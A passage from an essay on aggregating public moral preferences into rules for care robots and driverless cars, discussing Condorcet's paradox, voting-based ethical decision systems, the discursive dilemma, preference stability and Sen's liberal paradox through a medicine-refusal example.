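| Each group has a veto | 2 of 3 | No |

Approval is hard to measure because people's behaviour often differs from what they say. Baum gives the example of an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that asked her how she ought to drive would save energy. A patient might likewise say in a survey that her daughter should not be told about missed doses, but never turn off those messages on her own robot because they were on when it arrived. A designer who treated the patient's inaction as approval would be relying on a default that the designer had chosen.

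Some robots could measure and combine views continuously by adjusting their behaviour after every conversation, but this would give the most influence to whoever talks to them most. Baum describes how Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to be vulgar from a vocal minority of Twitter users. In a patient's home, the most vocal person might be a daughter who visits every day and complains about missed tablets.

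Combining views can also fail when everyone's opinion is perfectly sensible. Suppose three people rank what the robot should do after a refusal:

| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Accept it | Ask again | Phone the doctor |
| Daughter | Ask again | Phone the doctor | Accept it |
| Doctor | Phone the doctor | Accept it | Ask again |

Two of the three prefer accepting to asking again, two prefer asking again to phoning, and two prefer phoning to accepting, so whatever the robot does, a majority would prefer something else. This is Condorcet's paradox, which the French thinker described in 1785. Baum considers giving more weight to strong preferences, but then somebody has to compare how worried the daughter is with how much the patient wants privacy. If each regards her own position as non-negotiable, both preferences are in effect infinitely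 strong.

Baum concludes that designers should worry less about whether to follow public opinion and more about decisions such as who counts, which is mostly right but understates one advantage of consultation. The designer of the fictional survey still has to choose a method, but if she publishes the table, the patients can object that 30 other people outvoted them.

### A model of every voter

A survey covers only the situations it asks about. Noothigattu and colleagues designed a system that tries to get around this, which *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes. It has four steps:

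1. Collect people's choices between pairs of options.
2. Learn a model of each voter that predicts how she would rank any set of options, including new ones.
3. Combine these models into a single summary model.
4. When a decision comes up, apply a voting rule to the rankings that the summary model predicts.

The researchers built the system with Moral Machine data. It can decide a dilemma that nobody has voted on.

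A much simpler version for a care robot might learn how much weight three people give to health and privacy, then average the weights. Suppose telling the daughter about a missed dose gains 3 points for health and loses 4 for privacy.

| Person | Weight for health | Weight for privacy | Score for telling the daughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | 3 | −9 |
| Daughter | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Doctor | 4 | 2 | 4 |
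| Average | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The average score is above zero, so the robot tells the daughter. If the patient realizes how the system works, she can answer as if privacy mattered twice as much to her as it does. This raises her weight for privacy to 6 and the average to 3. The score falls to 3 × 3 − 3 × 4 = −3, so the robot keeps quiet.

Noothigattu and colleagues also partly solve the problem of choosing a voting rule. They say that option A "swap-dominates" option B if every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. They proved that an option that swap-dominates all the others is an acceptable outcome under any of the common voting rules. Under standard models, such an option always exists, so the choice between those rules hardly matters.

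But this works only because the third step has already combined the voters into one model. An average of scores cannot produce the circular preferences of Condorcet's paradox, even if the real voters' majority preferences are circular. The moral choice is now made in the averaging, where it is harder to notice. The system would also learn the players' preference for sparing the young, so a German carmaker would have to remove age from the model.

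A later extension, *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022), uses the more familiar standard that one option beats another if a majority prefers it. With natural assumptions about how preferences vary, both standards select the same option. The extension leaves strategic voting for future work. Manipulation can also happen before anyone votes. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) warns that someone could change society's values to bias the machines that follow them. For example, a company that sells monitoring services could run advertisements that make secrecy about medicine look irresponsible.

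### When majority rules contradict each other

Designers who want readable rules may prefer to vote on each rule separately. This can produce a contradiction even when every voter is consistent, a problem that philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose the patient, her daughter and her doctor vote on three statements:

| Statement | Patient | Daughter | Doctor | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
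| This robot should hand out medicine | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Any robot that hands out medicine must report refusals | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This robot must report refusals | No | No | Yes | No |

The patient wants a robot that brings her tablets and doesn't report it when she refuses them. The daughter would rather leave medicine to a nurse, so the robot would have nothing to report, but she thinks any robot that did the job would have to report refusals. The doctor wants the robot to bring the tablets and report refusals. Each person's view is consistent, but the majority positions contradict each other. Two of the three think the robot should hand out medicine, two think any robot that does so must report refusals, and two think this robot need not report them.

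A software checker could find the contradiction, but it couldn't determine which majority to overrule. If the designer counts only the votes on the first two statements and deduces the third, the robot reports refusals. If she counts the votes on the first and third, it hands out medicine but doesn't report refusals. Her choice of which votes to count therefore determines whether the doctor hears about a refused tablet.

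Requiring larger majorities can prevent this. If more than 75% of voters accept each of three statements, fewer than 25% reject each one, so fewer than 75% reject at least one and more than 25% accept all three. If those voters are consistent, the three statements can't contradict each other. The same reasoning works for four statements but fails for five, because five contradictory statements could each have 80% support if a different fifth of the voters rejected each one. The stricter standard also leaves more questions unanswered, including all three in this example.

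### Asking the same person again

All these methods assume that a person's answer today is the one she would give next week. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested this assumption in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They showed people pairs of fictional patients who needed a kidney transplant and asked which one should get the only kidney available. The patients differed in features such as how many years of life they would gain and how long they had been waiting.

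The team recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second. Participants could take part in ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features reordered so that people would be less likely to recognize the pairs. Three of the six were uncontroversial, with more than 90% of participants choosing the same patient. The other three were controversial, with agreement below 75%.

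In the larger study, people departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on the uncontroversial pairs, but 12% to 14% of the time on the controversial ones. Across both studies, the rate for controversial pairs was about 10% to 18%. Participants were less consistent on pairs they found difficult. Slips were probably not the main cause, because people in the second study could correct a choice and did so in fewer than 2% of cases. Boerstler and colleagues also cite an earlier study of dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, in which 8% to 20% of participants changed their verdict.

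These rates are low enough to show that people weren't answering at random, but they matter for surveys that require strong agreement. Suppose 80% of people usually support a rule, and everyone has a 13% chance of giving the opposite of their usual answer. A single survey would then find about 72% support, and the rule would miss a 75% threshold. Asking the same people several times would help, but asking more people would not, because the errors would still pull the result towards 50%.

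Models of individual voters have a similar problem. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each session and found that models trained on different sessions with the same person made significantly different predictions. A system like the one Noothigattu and colleagues built might therefore learn different values from the same patient on Monday and on Friday.

The study was small, and its questions were about strangers. A patient may have more stable views on who should be told about her own tablets. But any advance agreement should let her change her mind, and a careful designer would ask her on more than one day before relying on her answer.

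### Legitimacy instead of truth

Defenders of public input can accept Hume's objection and claim only that consulting the public makes a rule legitimate, as an election makes a government legitimate even if the voters chose badly. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that people will go on disagreeing about morality, so AI designers should look for principles that people can accept as fair despite their differences, rather than for the true moral theory. The patient might think the robot's rule is wrong and still accept that nobody imposed it on her arbitrarily.

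Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum, who described the three choices) and Slavkovik reply that choosing the procedure is itself a moral decision. They don't reject public input, but they want designers to state their assumptions openly and let people challenge and revise them.

Gabriel's argument still holds despite this reply, because people can often agree on a fair procedure when they can't agree on the result. But it supports surveys less than it may seem to. An election gives voters time to hear arguments, binds them to a result and lets them remove the winners later. Moral Machine players had no such debate, and nobody told them they were making rules for anyone else. The 223 Americans who answered questions about Annie had no authority over a patient they would never meet. By this standard, the German law on driverless cars is more legitimate than the Moral Machine's results because an elected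 parliament passed it and can amend it, even though it ignores the preference for saving the young.

### Rights that limit majorities

Another reply is that majorities may choose the rules as long as they respect individual rights. Rule 9 works this way, since it forbids German cars to take a pedestrian's age into account, however much public support there is for doing so. Baum and Slavkovik discuss a more general version by the economist Amartya Sen, who proposed that each person should have the final word on certain personal matters. They apply it to personal devices, including household robots. For example, if a user objects to nudity, her phone should be able to block it whatever most people think. A patient could similarly have the final word on who hears about her medication.

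Sen also proved that this condition can conflict with the seemingly undeniable one that a group should not choose an option if everyone in it prefers another. Suppose a family has one health monitor that reports to a doctor. The mother would most like nobody to wear it, but would rather wear it herself than have her daughter wear it. The daughter would most like her mother to wear it, but would rather wear it herself than have nobody wear it. If each decides for herself whether to wear it, the mother refuses and the daughter puts it on, even though both would have preferred the mother to wear it.

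This limits what any procedure can guarantee, but it is a weak reason to give up the right. The mother can still agree to wear the monitor after talking to her daughter. A robot that made her wear it because the calculation favoured it would take that decision away from her.

The bigger difficulty is deciding which rights there are. The commission's members disagreed about whether the number of people saved should matter, even though they worked under the same constitution. Kirchmair argues that the European Convention on Human Rights, unlike the usual reading of Germany's constitution, does not forbid programming a car to save the larger group. Anyone who appeals to rights also accepts Hume's point, because if a majority can violate a right, its approval is not enough to make a rule acceptable.

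### Testing public opinion against several theories

The philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane took the Moral Machine as their main example when they proposed "collective reflective equilibrium in practice" in 2021. Reflective equilibrium is John Rawls's name for adjusting principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. In the collective version, policymakers compare public attitudes with several competing ethical principles, and can then use some public preferences and justifiably disregard others. Public opinion counts for more where reasonable people disagree about the ethics than where the ethics is settled.

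The table shows how a policymaker might begin, using two theories.

| Public preference | Utilitarianism | Equal rights | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save humans before pets | Usually agrees | Agrees | Adopt it |
| Save more people | Agrees | Divided | Let public opinion count |
| Save the young | Usually agrees, because they have more years to lose | Disagrees | Depends on whether the disagreement is reasonable |
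| Save people of high status | Agrees only if their survival benefits others | Disagrees | Reject it |

This method handles the preference for high status better than a vote would, because the policymaker can reject the preference for a reason unrelated to how many people hold it, and can explain that reason to them.

Age is a harder case. If people can reasonably disagree about whether it should matter, public opinion should carry considerable weight, and most players wanted to save the young. The German commission would presumably answer that equal protection is not open to reasonable disagreement. Whoever decides whether the disagreement is reasonable largely determines the result. A vote among moral theories would raise the same problem, because somebody has to choose which theories to include.

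In the medicine-refusal case, a rule against forcing a patient to swallow a vitamin is easy to justify because the public, utilitarianism and a theory of rights all support it. When the medicine is for an illness like severe neck pain, the theories can conflict on whether the robot should tell the patient's doctor, and respondents to the survey about Annie were also divided. Public opinion therefore can't settle the question. The strongest remaining argument is Sen's, that the patient should decide for herself whether her doctor is told.
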